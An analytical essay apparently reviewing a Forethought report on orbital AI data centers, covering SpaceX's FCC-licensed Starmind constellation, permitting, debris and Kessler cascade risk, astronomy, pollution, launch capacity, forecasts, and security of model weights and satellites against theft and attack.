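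Orbital data centers may win some business even if they cost more than those on Earth. BCG expects them to take 10% to 15% of the world's AI data center market by 2040, worth $240 billion to $320 billion a year, even though it thinks they will remain more expensive. It expects customers to include governments that want to process citizens' data without sending it through other countries, and companies with large batches of work that can wait. The governments might well pay extra, but the companies have little reason to, since they can send that work to wherever on Earth power is cheapest.

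## Permits, crowded orbits and pollution

A company might pay more to compute in orbit if it could build there sooner, and Forethought thinks permits might make that possible. Each data center on Earth needs its own approvals, usually from several layers of government, while a satellite operator deals with a few federal agencies once and can then keep launching. If rules and building times on Earth stay about the same, Forethought thinks space may soon be the fastest place to build, even if it isn't the cheapest.

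Forethought acknowledges that this advantage depends on politics. Two executive orders, from August and December 2025, directed US agencies to drop or speed up environmental reviews of rocket launches, and a later president could reverse both. A new head of the FCC might scrutinize SpaceX's plans more closely. The government could also make building on Earth easier, for example by creating zones where developers don't need the usual permits.

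### Opposition on Earth

Developers can already avoid the wait for a grid connection. xAI opened its Memphis data center in 122 days, which Forethought attributes to on-site power and prefabricated construction. SpaceX waited 299 days for its Starmind license, although that license covers up to a million satellites, while xAI's permits covered one site.

Local opposition is harder to avoid, because people live near private power plants too. Forethought cites an industry tracker's estimate that by mid-2025 local resistance had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of US projects. At van Berkel's $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, that is between 1.6 and 2.8 gigawatts, which is small compared with the 100 gigawatts that companies may build by 2030. Forethought concluded that permits and regulation were a growing problem but didn't yet limit construction.

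The opposition has grown since then. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The opponents' reasons were utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

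Forethought thinks complaints about data centers' water use are overblown. It says that even if US data centers grew a hundredfold, they would probably still use a fairly small share of the country's water. Air pollution is a harder complaint for developers to answer, because the cheapest off-grid plants burn gas. They could switch to solar panels and batteries, but these would cost much more and need far more land. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of solar-powered data centers would cover 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometers, nearly all of it for generating power.

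Forty-one local votes still leave most of the country open to data centers, and a developer that one town turns away can try another. The votes would matter much more if whole states did the same. Forethought expects building on Earth to get harder as the industry grows, and the votes support that.

### How Starmind got its license

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026, and the FCC published the application for comment five days later. The American Astronomical Society, the satellite company Viasat and Amazon's satellite subsidiary, Kuiper, asked the agency to refuse it, according to ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers in space* (2026). Viasat and Amazon compete with Starlink, so they had a commercial reason to object whatever the application's merits, but the astronomers did not.

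Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, asked for a "robust technical review" of all the proposed constellations, not only SpaceX's. The foundation wanted the FCC to consider the extra launches, the satellites burning up in the atmosphere and the combined effect on astronomy, as well as radio interference. SpaceX answered its critics on 16 March in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026).

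The FCC changed its rules twice while it considered the case. In July, it adopted a licensing overhaul that speeds up applications and sets clear criteria for whether they serve the public interest. According to the FCC (2026), the new rules also require operators to share satellite location data, which should help them avoid collisions.

The second change came on 30 September, when the FCC exempted space activities from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major decisions (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the change. Neal (2026) argues on its behalf, in *Letter to Chairman Carr in Support of FCC Report and Order to Modernize NEPA*, that NEPA doesn't apply because the FCC licenses only a satellite's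 communications. Neal adds that the FCC's rules on orbital debris remain in force.

Eight weeks later, on 25 November, the FCC approved Starmind in order DA 26-1273, finding that the constellation would serve the public interest and complied with the agency's debris rules. It dismissed the objections about the environment and astronomy as outside its authority. The environmental law group Earthjustice accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental effects, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Grossman's *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (2026). Critics were also concerned about harm to wildlife, according to Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026).

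The astronomers' reply to the FCC is the strongest of these objections. They say the FCC has to consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can. If they are right and the FCC does not consider it, SpaceX can put a million satellites in orbit without any US agency deciding whether their combined effect on the sky is acceptable.

### What the license settles

EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute Modules* (2026) reports that the FCC conditionally granted part of SpaceX's application and deferred the rest. SpaceX had asked for altitudes of up to 2,000 kilometers, and the highest approved orbit is at 1,002 kilometers, so the deferred part presumably includes everything above that.

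The FCC was more cautious about high orbits in January 2026, when it approved more Starlink satellites but put off a decision on 14,988 others that SpaceX wanted to fly above 600 kilometers, according to SatNews (2026). It has since approved orbits at about 1,000 kilometers for Starmind.

The license also sets four deadlines, which Smith lists. The table adds the satellites' computing power if each carried 120 kilowatts, like SpaceX's planned AI1, and the average number SpaceX would have to launch each year between deadlines. The computing figures are only a guide because SpaceX plans different versions for different orbits.

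| Deadline | Satellites deployed | Computing (GW) | Launched per year since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 0.00012 | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 12 | 50,000 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 60 | 133,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 | 250,000 |

SpaceX could meet the first deadline with a single satellite, and it plans to launch two prototypes in early 2027. To meet the last deadline, it would have to launch about 100 times as many satellites a year as the 2,500 Starlinks it launched in 2025, not counting replacements. The license therefore lets SpaceX hold its place for seven years at almost no cost, but is weak evidence of how much it will build.

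For SpaceX, the case confirms Forethought's claim about permits. The FCC decided the company's application in under ten months, and that single application covers more computing than forecasters expect the whole industry to build on the ground by 2030. Smith reports that five of the nine companies on Secure World's list of planned constellations are American and need FCC approval, but only SpaceX has it so far. According to David, the FCC intends to decide the other applications quickly.

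Even SpaceX needs more than one permit, because its FCC license doesn't change the separate federal cap on Starship launches. The license also may not be final. FCC staff issued it under delegated authority (the "DA" in the order's number), without a vote by the commissioners. Opponents can ask the commissioners to review it and, if that fails, go to court. Three new presidential terms will begin before the last deadline, and a future Congress could require some agency to protect the atmosphere or the night sky from satellites. The orbital side of Forethought's sixth premise, that regulators will allow a large constellation, looks much stronger than it did in May, but partly because nobody in government has yet had to rule on the main objections.

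### Collisions in crowded orbits

Forethought concludes from Starlink's record that debris "isn't a meaningful issue" for orbital data centers. Starlink satellites have spent a combined total of roughly 27,000 years in orbit without a confirmed failure from a debris strike. They steer themselves out of the way more than 300,000 times a year, or 35 to 40 times each. Forethought adds that the risk to each satellite doesn't grow with the number of orbital data centers.

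The record is good, but a fleet of a million satellites could still lose many to debris. If debris destroyed one satellite per 9,000 satellite-years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no losses in 27,000 satellite-years, and a million satellites would lose about 110 a year. Debris could also have disabled a satellite without anyone being able to confirm the cause.

Larger satellites are easier to hit. By Forethought's figures for solar arrays, a satellite with 120 kilowatts of computing needs about 980 square meters of panels. That is nearly four times the area of a Starlink V3's array, and the Starlinks in the record were smaller than the V3. Many hits would only make a hole in a panel, but the Starlink record still can't simply be applied to these larger satellites. The record also comes mostly from orbits around 550 kilometers, while Starmind's license extends to 1,002 kilometers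 and Forethought calls sun-synchronous orbits one of the most debris-filled regions.

SpaceX could easily absorb the loss of 110 satellites a year out of a million. The debris they leave behind is a more serious problem. Forethought is right that adding satellites doesn't increase the risk to each one from existing debris, but the satellites also add traffic, and some of them will create new debris.

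Increasing the number of satellites from 10,000 to a million would increase the number of pairs that could collide 10,000-fold, from about 50 million to about 500 billion. SpaceX can arrange its working satellites so that most of these pairs never come close, but it can't do that with satellites that have failed. If 1.1% of a million satellites failed within three years, the same share as for Starlink's V2 satellites, there would be 11,000 dead satellites, about as many as there are in the whole Starlink network today.

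Even at the present rate of 35 to 40 maneuvers per satellite a year, a million satellites would make more than one maneuver every second. Computers can plan that many, but each maneuver changes the predictions that other operators use for their own satellites.

Smith notes that a satellite following the line between day and night can cross the equator northbound at either dawn or dusk. The dawn and dusk groups travel around almost the same ring in opposite directions. If they shared an altitude, they would meet at nearly 15 kilometers per second, so operators will have to agree on one direction or keep the groups at different altitudes.

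### The Kessler cascade

A collision at that speed can turn two satellites into thousands of fragments, each of which can hit something else. In 1978, the NASA scientist Donald Kessler described how such collisions could cause more collisions until some orbits became unusable. This is now called the Kessler syndrome or Kessler cascade.

Whether a cascade grows depends on how many further collisions each collision causes:

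further collisions = dangerous fragments × yearly chance that each hits a satellite × years they stay in orbit

Suppose, for illustration, that a collision makes 1,000 dangerous fragments, that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of hitting a satellite, and that they stay up for five years. Each collision then causes an average of 0.5 more collisions, and the cascade dies out. With ten times as many satellites at the same altitude, a fragment is ten times as likely to hit one, so each collision causes an average of five more and the cascade grows.

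This is why the record of thousands of satellites is weak evidence of how a million would fare. A fleet can operate for years without a loss and still be so crowded that a single accident or deliberate attack would set off a chain of collisions. Working satellites can dodge fragments large enough to track, which lowers the second number in the formula, but not the many smaller ones.

The third number, how long fragments stay in orbit, depends on altitude. At 500 kilometers, the thin air usually brings debris down within a few years, but near 1,000 kilometers this can take centuries. If the fragments in the example stayed up for 100 years instead of five, each collision would cause ten more collisions, even without more satellites.

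Forethought says that a constellation on the scale SpaceX proposes would raise the risk of a cascade of collisions and require better traffic management and, eventually, ways of removing debris. But it doesn't expect this to stop a meaningful share of AI computing from moving to orbit. It suggests relieving congestion by putting some satellites in higher orbits, which it says would cost slightly more.

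Higher orbits offer more room but look like a poor solution, because debris lasts far longer there and the chips would be exposed to much more radiation. A safer plan would use fewer satellites with more computing on each, and keep them low enough for atmospheric drag to pull down any that fail. Meeting Forethought's threshold of 10% of new capacity would take far fewer than a million satellites. Ten gigawatts would take about 83,000 the size of AI1, which is still five times the number of active satellites today if, as Grossman's figures imply, there are about 16,500.

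### The night sky

Satellites are bright because they reflect sunlight, and a data center in an orbit that gives it constant solar power is always lit. The American Astronomical Society says Starmind's satellites would be larger and therefore brighter than existing ones, and would stay visible for longer. SpaceX is making its satellites less reflective, but a satellite 70 meters across has a large surface to darken.

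The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs large telescopes in Chile, submitted its own analysis to the FCC with the International Astronomical Union and Britain's Royal Astronomical Society. Olivier Hainaut led the peer-reviewed study, which covers several planned constellations. It finds that they would make it harder to observe distant galaxies, some Earth-like planets and even asteroids that might hit the Earth. ESO accepts that individual satellites are getting dimmer but says there would be too many streaks across its images to correct for.

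If satellites at 600 kilometers were evenly spread around the Earth, about 4% of them would be above any one observer's horizon. For a million satellites, that is about 43,000, compared with the few thousand stars a person can see on a dark night. At least in the middle of the night, most of the satellites would be too faint to see without a telescope or hidden in the Earth's shadow.

Satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit would interfere with astronomy most around sunset and sunrise. Seen from the equator, those at 600 kilometers would stay above the horizon for about an hour and a half after sunset. They would stay up longer at higher latitudes, and in the far north and south they could be visible all night. Twilight is also the only time astronomers can search for asteroids close to the Sun. A million satellites would also produce radio noise, which would interfere with radio telescopes.

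Forethought's final comparison of computing in orbit and on Earth has rows for land use and carbon but none for astronomy. Astronomers in many countries are already organized against these constellations, so the omission affects the forecast, though not the cost of a satellite. ESO wants an international body to assess projects like Starmind, but nobody has set one up yet, and the US would be unlikely to submit to one under the present administration.

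### Carbon

Moving data centers to orbit would cut carbon emissions if the alternative is burning gas. Forethought estimates that building and replacing a constellation emits 20 to 45 times less carbon than a data center on a gas-powered grid emits in a year of operation. Compared with an off-grid plant that uses solar panels and some gas, the constellation emits two to five times less. This smaller advantage is consistent with Forethought's cost model, in which the off-grid plant's gas turbine runs a tenth of the time. A data center that runs entirely on renewable power would be cleaner than one in orbit.

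A rough check suggests that launches make up most of Forethought's estimate. Starship burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane per flight, producing some 2,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 41 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt, a gigawatt takes 273 launches every five years, which emit about 148,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. An efficient gas plant supplying a gigawatt emits around 3.5 million tonnes a year, 24 times as much. With Forethought's lightest satellite, at 19 kilograms per kilowatt, the gas plant would emit 51 times as much as the launches.

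These ratios leave out emissions from making the satellites. The low end of Forethought's range allows only about three tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of hardware for the heavier satellite, and smelting a tonne of aluminum typically emits several times that. The true figure for orbit could easily be two or three times Forethought's. Orbit would still be far cleaner than a gas-powered grid, but it might have no advantage over solar power with a little gas.

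### Soot and metals in the upper atmosphere

Rockets also release soot directly into the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the ozone. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but in the stratosphere it can stay for years, absorbing sunlight and warming the air around it. Forethought considers the effect negligible at today's launch rates but thinks it may become meaningful with the thousands of Starship flights that a 100-gigawatt constellation would need. At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, replacing that constellation every five years would take about 5,500 flights a year. Starship's methane burns more cleanly than the kerosene in many older rockets, so past measurements may overstate its soot, but nobody has observed the effect of anything close to this many launches.

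The satellites themselves could be a bigger problem. Operators usually dispose of a satellite in low orbit by letting it burn up in the atmosphere, which turns its aluminum into fine particles of aluminum oxide. Forethought cites research suggesting these particles could damage the ozone layer, change temperatures high in the atmosphere and disturb the winds around the poles. It estimates that 100 gigawatts of orbital data centers would produce 30 to 70 times as much aluminum oxide as the satellite constellations that companies already plan.

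That estimate is consistent with the weights of the satellites. According to Smith, SpaceX plans 42,000 Starlinks. If each weighed two tonnes, like a V3, and lasted five years, about 16,800 tonnes would burn up each year. For 100 gigawatts of orbital data centers at 41 kilograms per kilowatt, the total would be 820,000 tonnes a year, 49 times as much. If the satellites were as light as Musk promises, at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, it would be 200,000 tonnes. With a full Starmind constellation, 200,000 satellites would reenter every year, or one every two and a half minutes.

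Lighter satellites would reduce launch costs, soot and metal pollution, so SpaceX already has a strong incentive to make them. But even at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, about 12 times as much mass would burn up in the atmosphere as from the planned Starlinks. The effects on ozone are uncertain and may be minor. If they aren't, governments would have to regulate a constellation already in use, which is usually harder than setting conditions before it is built.

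Forethought proposes moving old satellites into a graveyard orbit, away from working ones, instead of burning them up. Raising a satellite from 600 to 2,000 kilometers requires a speed change of about 660 meters per second. An efficient electric thruster could do this with a manageable amount of propellant, roughly 3% of the satellite's mass. But satellites left at that height would stay there, and a million-satellite constellation would add 200,000 dead ones each year, or two million in a decade, none of them able to steer. Keeping metal out of the atmosphere this way would make a Kessler cascade more likely, unless operators also found a way to collect or recycle the dead satellites.

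## How fast orbital computing could grow

Pollution and crowding on this scale would take thousands of launches a year. SpaceX launched Starship four times between January and early December 2026. How much computing a given number of launches could add is a short calculation:

computing added per year = launches per year × payload ÷ mass per kilowatt

Each launch carrying 150 tonnes of satellites that weigh 41 kilograms per kilowatt adds about 3.7 megawatts. The table also includes the lighter satellites from Forethought's second and third cost scenarios.

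| Launches per year | Where the number comes from | GW per year at 41 kg/kW | At 34 kg/kW | At 19 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Present limit at SpaceX's Texas site | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 145 | US cap, according to Forethought | 0.53 | 0.64 | 1.1 |
| 576 | Cap if regulators approve the Texas expansion | 2.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,095 | Forethought's slow scenario | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| 5,075 | 35 times the cap | 18.6 | 22.4 | 40.1 |
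| 10,000 | Forethought's fast scenario | 36.6 | 44.1 | 78.9 |

The 150-tonne payload used in the table may be too high. On an earnings call on 20 October, Elon Musk said that Flight 14 had carried only about half a full load, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). If he meant half by weight, a full load today is closer to 90 tonnes, and every figure in the table falls by about 40%.

### The slow and fast scenarios

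In Forethought's slow scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable only in mid-2030. By 2031, three factories have built 18 Starships, and each spends six days on the ground between flights. If all 18 launch every six days, they make 18 × 365 ÷ 6 = 1,095 launches in 2031, or three a day, and carry about 4 gigawatts. This calculation leaves no time for the flights themselves. If each flight takes a day, the total drops to 939 launches and 3.4 gigawatts.

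The harder assumption is that each ship flies 61 times in a year. That is nearly twice as many flights as the most-used Falcon booster has ever made, and Forethought's cost estimate of about $100 per kilogram assumes that a ship lasts for only ten. Eighteen ships that lasted ten flights each would carry about 0.7 gigawatts. At ten flights per ship, SpaceX would have to build 110 ships a year to reach 1,095 launches. The slow scenario assumes that Starship matures late, but its assumptions about how well Starship works after that are optimistic.

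In Forethought's fast scenario, Starship is rapidly reusable by 2027. SpaceX finishes two more factories by the end of that year, has at least 48 ships by early 2028 and makes more than 10,000 launches during 2028. By the end of 2030, up to 100 gigawatts of computing are running in orbit. Forethought assumes that a ship can fly once a day, but 48 ships could make 10,000 launches in a year if each flew every 42 hours.

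Flying 10,000 launches a year for three years would carry 110 gigawatts to orbit. After losing 9% of the chips each year, about 96 gigawatts would still work at the end of 2030, which roughly matches the 100-gigawatt figure. This again requires ships that last a very long time. If each ship lasted only 25 flights, as Forethought's $50 launch cost assumes, SpaceX would need 400 new ships a year.

Forethought's fast scenario is also faster than SpaceX's own plans. According to *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, Musk has said that SpaceX is aiming for 10,000 launches a year by 2030, two years later than in the scenario. On the October call, he said he expected weekly launches at some point in the first half of 2027 and two a week in the second half, which would make at most about 80 launches that year. If SpaceX then multiplied its launches by five every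 year, it would make 400 in 2028, 2,000 in 2029 and 10,000 in 2030. Even if every launch carried only computers, those three years would carry about 45 gigawatts, less than half of the fast scenario's total.

### Turnaround and factories

The gap between flights is the input with the least evidence. SpaceX aims to fly each ship three times a day. According to Forethought, its record for reflying a Falcon booster, which doesn't go to orbit, is nine days. Starship's boosters have so far taken at least four months between flights. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in October that the company hoped to refly an upper stage for the first time in early 2027.

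Time in orbit also limits how often a ship can fly. If each mission lasted 22.5 hours, as Flight 15 did, a ship flying every 42 hours would have less than 20 hours on the ground for inspection, stacking, loading and fueling. Shorter missions would help, but a ship has to wait in orbit until its path passes near the landing site.

Building ships looks easier than reflying them. SpaceX has used up a new Starship about every two months since May, the rate the slow scenario assumes for a single factory. SpaceX planned to finish two large assembly buildings, called Gigabays, in Texas and Florida by the end of 2026, and has discussed eventually building a Starship a day. For comparison, Boeing makes about 40 737 airliners a month, and Tesla opened a new car factory roughly every 14 months between 2016 and 2022.

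Forethought also cites a rise in Falcon production from about 25 rockets in 2020 to 165 in 2025. These figures must be for launches rather than newly built rockets, since SpaceX reuses its boosters. Falcon launches grew by about 46% a year, whereas Starship launches would have to almost triple every year to get from five in 2026 to the slow scenario's 1,095 in 2031.

### The launch cap

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US rocket launches, limits how often Starship can fly from each site. Forethought adds up the site approvals to get 145 launches a year, but the limit in practice is lower. The FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) gives a maximum of 25 a year at Starbase, SpaceX's Starship test site in Texas. Another 76 would come from pad 37 at Cape Canaveral in Florida, but Bower's *Proposal* (2026) describes these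 as part of a license application, so SpaceX doesn't yet have permission for them.

A limit of 25 launches a year didn't matter in 2026 but could in 2027, because two launches a week would reach it in three months. Musk's schedule therefore depends on new approvals as well as on the rocket.

SpaceX has asked to raise the Starbase limit to 100 launches a year and then, within several years, to 456. In the second phase it would launch only on weekdays, almost twice a day. The FAA is still deciding what its environmental review should cover. It extended the comment deadline to 7 December, according to Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026), and will publish a draft review later.

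If the FAA approves everything and the Florida limits stay the same, the cap would rise to about 576 launches a year. This is four times the present cap but far short of the 35-fold increase that Forethought thinks necessary. Most of the difference would have to come from new sites. SpaceX has announced one in Louisiana, which Musk says might eventually have 20 or more launch towers. For 20 towers to handle 10,000 launches a year, each would have to launch a Starship and catch two returning stages every 17.5 hours.

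The federal government is trying to make approvals easier. In July, the FAA moved to reduce environmental reviews for commercial launches (Pawlyk, 2026, *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches*). Johnson, a critic of the agency's plans, describes a proposed rule that would let the FAA waive requirements of 13 federal laws, including the Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act (2026, *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too*). Johnson points out that the FAA's own projections range from 500 to 10,000 launches a year, so the agency would be giving up reviews without knowing what it was approving.

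Orbital computing needs less than a 35-fold increase to pass Forethought's test of supplying 10% of new data center capacity. If companies build 100 gigawatts on the ground over four years, or 25 a year, orbit reaches 10% of the combined total with 2.8 gigawatts a year. That takes about 760 launches a year, five times the present cap. If companies build 50 gigawatts a year on the ground, orbit needs about 1,500 launches a year. The slow scenario's 4 gigawatts would be between 7% and 14% of new capacity in 2031. Forethought calls that amount negligible, but it is negligible only as a share of all the computing that exists by then.

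### Satellites and chips

If each satellite carried 120 kilowatts of computing, like AI1, the slow scenario would need about 33,000 satellites in 2031 and the fast scenario 305,000 a year. SpaceX launched about 2,500 Starlinks in 2025.

SpaceX plans to build the new satellites in Bastrop, Texas, at a factory called Gigasat. Grush and Arroyo (2026) report in *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite* that the factory will cover more than 11 million square feet. Musk argues that an AI satellite is easier to design than a Starlink because it is mostly solar cells, a radiator and laser links, without the complicated antennas. Forethought thinks this sort of argument understates the difficulty, since nobody has mass-produced satellites that shed so much heat and power so many chips. But it expects manufacturers to solve these problems while they wait for cheap launches. That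 seems right for the first few thousand satellites, but much less certain for 300,000 a year.

SpaceX's first deadlines haven't arrived yet, so it is too early to tell whether the company will meet its schedule. *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in September that the first satellites would launch in 2027. Two prototypes, due early that year, would together have about a quarter of a megawatt. Musk expects SpaceX to add 10 gigawatts of computing on the ground in the same year, about 40,000 times as much.

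Forethought expects chip production to limit orbital computing more than launches do once Starship is mature. At half a million to a million chips per gigawatt, the fast scenario would use 18 to 37 million top-end chips a year. Musk says SpaceX is now installing about 200,000 a month, or 2.4 million a year. SpaceX and Tesla plan to build their own chip plant, Terafab, with 100 million square feet of floor space, but it is still at the planning stage and so is unlikely to supply much of the fast scenario's demand in 2028.

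The fast scenario would also require about $940 billion of computing hardware a year, at Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX's highest spending guidance so far is for the last quarter of 2026, when it expected to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on all its investments, an annual rate of about $150 billion. The slow scenario needs about $100 billion of hardware in 2031, so money alone wouldn't rule it out.

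A chip shortage limits data centers on the ground just as much, so it needn't reduce orbit's share. That share depends on whether chips or power run out first. If chips are scarce, companies will want them on the ground, where a technician can replace a failed chip or at least reuse its power and cooling. If chips sit in warehouses waiting for electricity, orbit becomes more attractive. Musk said in October that power, cooling and electrical equipment hold AI back more than chips do, but his remedy was to build up to 20 gigawatts of power and cooling on the ground in 2027. If SpaceX builds even half of that, it will weaken the best reason for anyone to put computers in space before 2030.

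### The fast scenario and Forethought's conclusion

The fast scenario has up to 100 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030, as much as Forethought expects companies to build on the ground by then. Yet Forethought concludes that a shift to orbit will "almost surely not" come "before the decade is out". The scenario is at odds with this conclusion even if the decade ends in 2029, because at 10,000 launches a year from 2028, there would be more than 70 gigawatts in orbit by the end of that year.

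The two statements are compatible only if the fast scenario is extremely unlikely. Forethought describes its scenarios as rough upper and lower forecasts and says it is especially uncertain about them, but it also calls them best guesses and gives no probability for either. Its summary says a meaningful share before 2030 is "unlikely", which is weaker than "almost surely not" and would allow the fast scenario to be more probable.

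The stronger wording looks right. Starship put working Starlink V3 satellites in orbit in 2026, as the fast scenario requires, but the scenario also requires rapid reuse in 2027 and 10,000 launches in 2028. Even on Musk's October schedule, SpaceX would enter 2028 launching about 100 times a year. The fast scenario is best treated as a calculation of what the rockets could do if nothing went wrong.

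Even the slow scenario assumes three Starship launches a day in 2031, so it isn't a true lower limit either. A reader of Forethought's newsletter put the chance of either daily launches or a launch cost of $100 per kilogram by 2032 at less than 5%. That seems too low for daily launches, given that SpaceX has now recovered both stages, though never on the same flight. But Forethought has no scenario in which Starship works but flies only a few hundred times a year, which may be the most likely outcome for 2031.

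### Other forecasts

Forecasts of orbital computing seem to disagree by more than a decade, partly because they predict different things.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Orbit is the cheapest place for AI | 2028–2029 |
| Musk | 10,000 Starship launches a year | 2030 |
| Forethought | Orbit can match the ground on cost | 2029–2031 |
| Forethought | Orbit has a meaningful share of AI computing | 2030s |
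| Bain & Company | Orbital data centers begin to scale | Early 2030s |
| Bain & Company | Costs begin to favor orbit | Mid-2030s |
| Google's researchers | Launch price falls to $200 per kilogram or less | Mid-2030s |
| Mason, of Planet | Orbit can compete with the ground | About 2036 |
| BCG | Orbit has 10–15% of the AI data center market | 2040 |

Only Musk expects orbital data centers to be cheaper than those on the ground before 2029. Griessel reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has publicly doubted that Starmind could provide meaningful capacity. Altman competes with SpaceX in AI, so his doubts warrant about as much skepticism as Musk's confidence.

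Falcon's growth suggests the later dates are more likely. If Starship flies 80 times in 2027, as Musk's schedule implies, and its launch rate then grows as fast as Falcon's did between 2020 and 2025, it will reach the slow scenario's 1,095 launches a year in 2034. The launch rate could grow faster, because SpaceX has more money now and wants to launch 100,000 Starlinks. But 80 launches in 2027 would be a remarkable jump from four or five in 2026.

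Bain & Company expects orbital data centers to start growing several years before they become cheaper than those on Earth. It says the strongest sign of demand would be a sustained slowdown in building on Earth, with longer waits for grid connections and rising electricity prices. A company that couldn't get power at any reasonable price might accept the extra cost of orbit, as long as Starship had launches to spare.

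### What "absent transformative AI" leaves out

Forethought's forecast assumes that no AI as transformative as the industrial revolution arrives first, a condition Musk's forecasts don't include. On the October call, he predicted that demand for bandwidth could grow a thousandfold in three to five years, because AI agents would far outnumber people and each would use more data. He also said SpaceX's annualized revenue could reach between $500 billion and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, up from a projected $100 billion at the end of 2026. Musk has obvious reasons to tell investors this. But if he believes it, his date for orbital computing assumes something close to the transformative AI that Forethought excludes, and the two forecasts differ partly because they assume different things about AI.

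Suppose SpaceX is launching 400 Starships a year at the start of 2029, and transformative AI then lets it double that rate every six months. By the end of 2030 it would have made about 4,300 launches, enough to put 16 gigawatts of computing in orbit. That would be around 14% of the new capacity added over those two years if companies also built 50 gigawatts a year on the ground.

But transformative AI would presumably also help build power plants and data centers on Earth, where engineers can test a new design without waiting for a launch. Some of the delays, such as public comment periods and the years it takes to see how a heat shield wears, don't depend much on how clever the engineers are. Over a few years, AI might help data centers on the ground as much as those in orbit.

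The condition still weakens "almost surely". Suppose a reader thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving early enough to matter, and that orbit would then have a 20% chance of reaching a meaningful share by the end of 2030. If the chance without transformative AI is 2%, the overall chance is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. That is still unlikely, but it isn't negligible for a reader who expects transformative AI soon.

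Forethought says that computing in space could grow nine orders of magnitude beyond the limit on Earth, which is about the ratio between the Sun's total output and the sunlight that reaches this planet. With ordinary economic growth, that ratio does not affect where anyone builds a data center in 2035. For the 2030s, it matters more whether AI can run factories and build more of them without human labor. If it could, companies might reach the limits of land and power on Earth within decades, and would then have to expand into space even if it cost more.

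## Theft, attack and control of computers in orbit

Forethought concludes that an orbital data center would be substantially harder to steal from than one on Earth but easier to destroy.

### Stealing a model

A thief would mainly want a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. RAND, a US research organization, rates defenses against this theft on five security levels. SL-1 should stop amateurs, SL-3 organized criminals and insiders, and SL-5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments. Forethought says that no existing facility reaches SL-5, and that a task force working on the standard expects reaching it to take at least five years and substantial government support.

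Insiders and intruders with physical access are among the hardest threats to stop, but an orbital data center has no staff on site, no USB ports and no maintenance visits. Although another spacecraft could approach it, Forethought thinks an operator could make physical theft nearly impossible by building it without docking ports, external data connections or removable storage.

Forethought goes too far when it says that orbit removes the insider threat almost entirely. The engineers who write and update a model's software work remotely, so a dishonest one could do harm without touching a server. The people who build the satellites could also tamper with them before launch.

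Orbit also protects only the copies of a model kept there. If labs keep training their largest models on the ground, as Forethought expects at first, thieves can target the copy at the training site. Suppose a lab has one training site and 20 sites that answer requests, each with a 1% chance of theft per year. The chance of at least one theft in a given year is 1 − 0.99²¹, or 19%. Moving the 20 other sites to orbit would reduce it to 1%, plus whatever risk the satellites and their control systems add.

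That added risk could be large, because ground stations and mission control are open to the same attacks as any other computer network. Forethought gives the example of an attack in February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, in which hackers broke into a ground network belonging to the satellite company Viasat and disabled thousands of customers' modems across Europe. The attackers wanted to cause disruption, not steal anything, and the satellite kept working. But an intruder who reached the control system of an orbital data center could send commands to every satellite at once, and the owner couldn't send a technician to disconnect them.

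Forethought suggests launching satellites without model weights on board, then either uploading the weights over an encrypted link or training the model in orbit. The operator would design the system so that the weights never have to come back down.

Slow links to the ground would protect models from theft less than they seem to. A 120-kilowatt satellite that answers only text questions needs about 10 megabits per second, and sending a one-terabyte model to the ground at that rate would take nine days. But a gigawatt of these satellites is about 8,300 machines, and many might hold the same model. If all of them did and each sent a different piece, the whole model would reach the ground in 96 seconds. To prevent this, the operator would have to check what the satellites were sending, as it would at a large data center on Earth. Limiting total traffic wouldn't work, since customers' answers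 would add up to just as much data.

### Ways to attack a constellation

Secure World Foundation (2026) tracks 13 countries that are developing ways to attack or disrupt satellites. The table compares the main methods. The dollar figure for missiles is Forethought's, and the other entries are qualitative because reliable public prices don't exist.

| Attack | Cost to the attacker | Loss to the defender | What holds the attacker back |
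|---|---|---|---|
| Missile from the ground | Tens of millions of dollars per shot | One satellite | Debris threatens its own satellites |
| Deliberate release of debris | Perhaps a single launch | Potentially most satellites near one altitude | Debris harms every country that uses the orbit |
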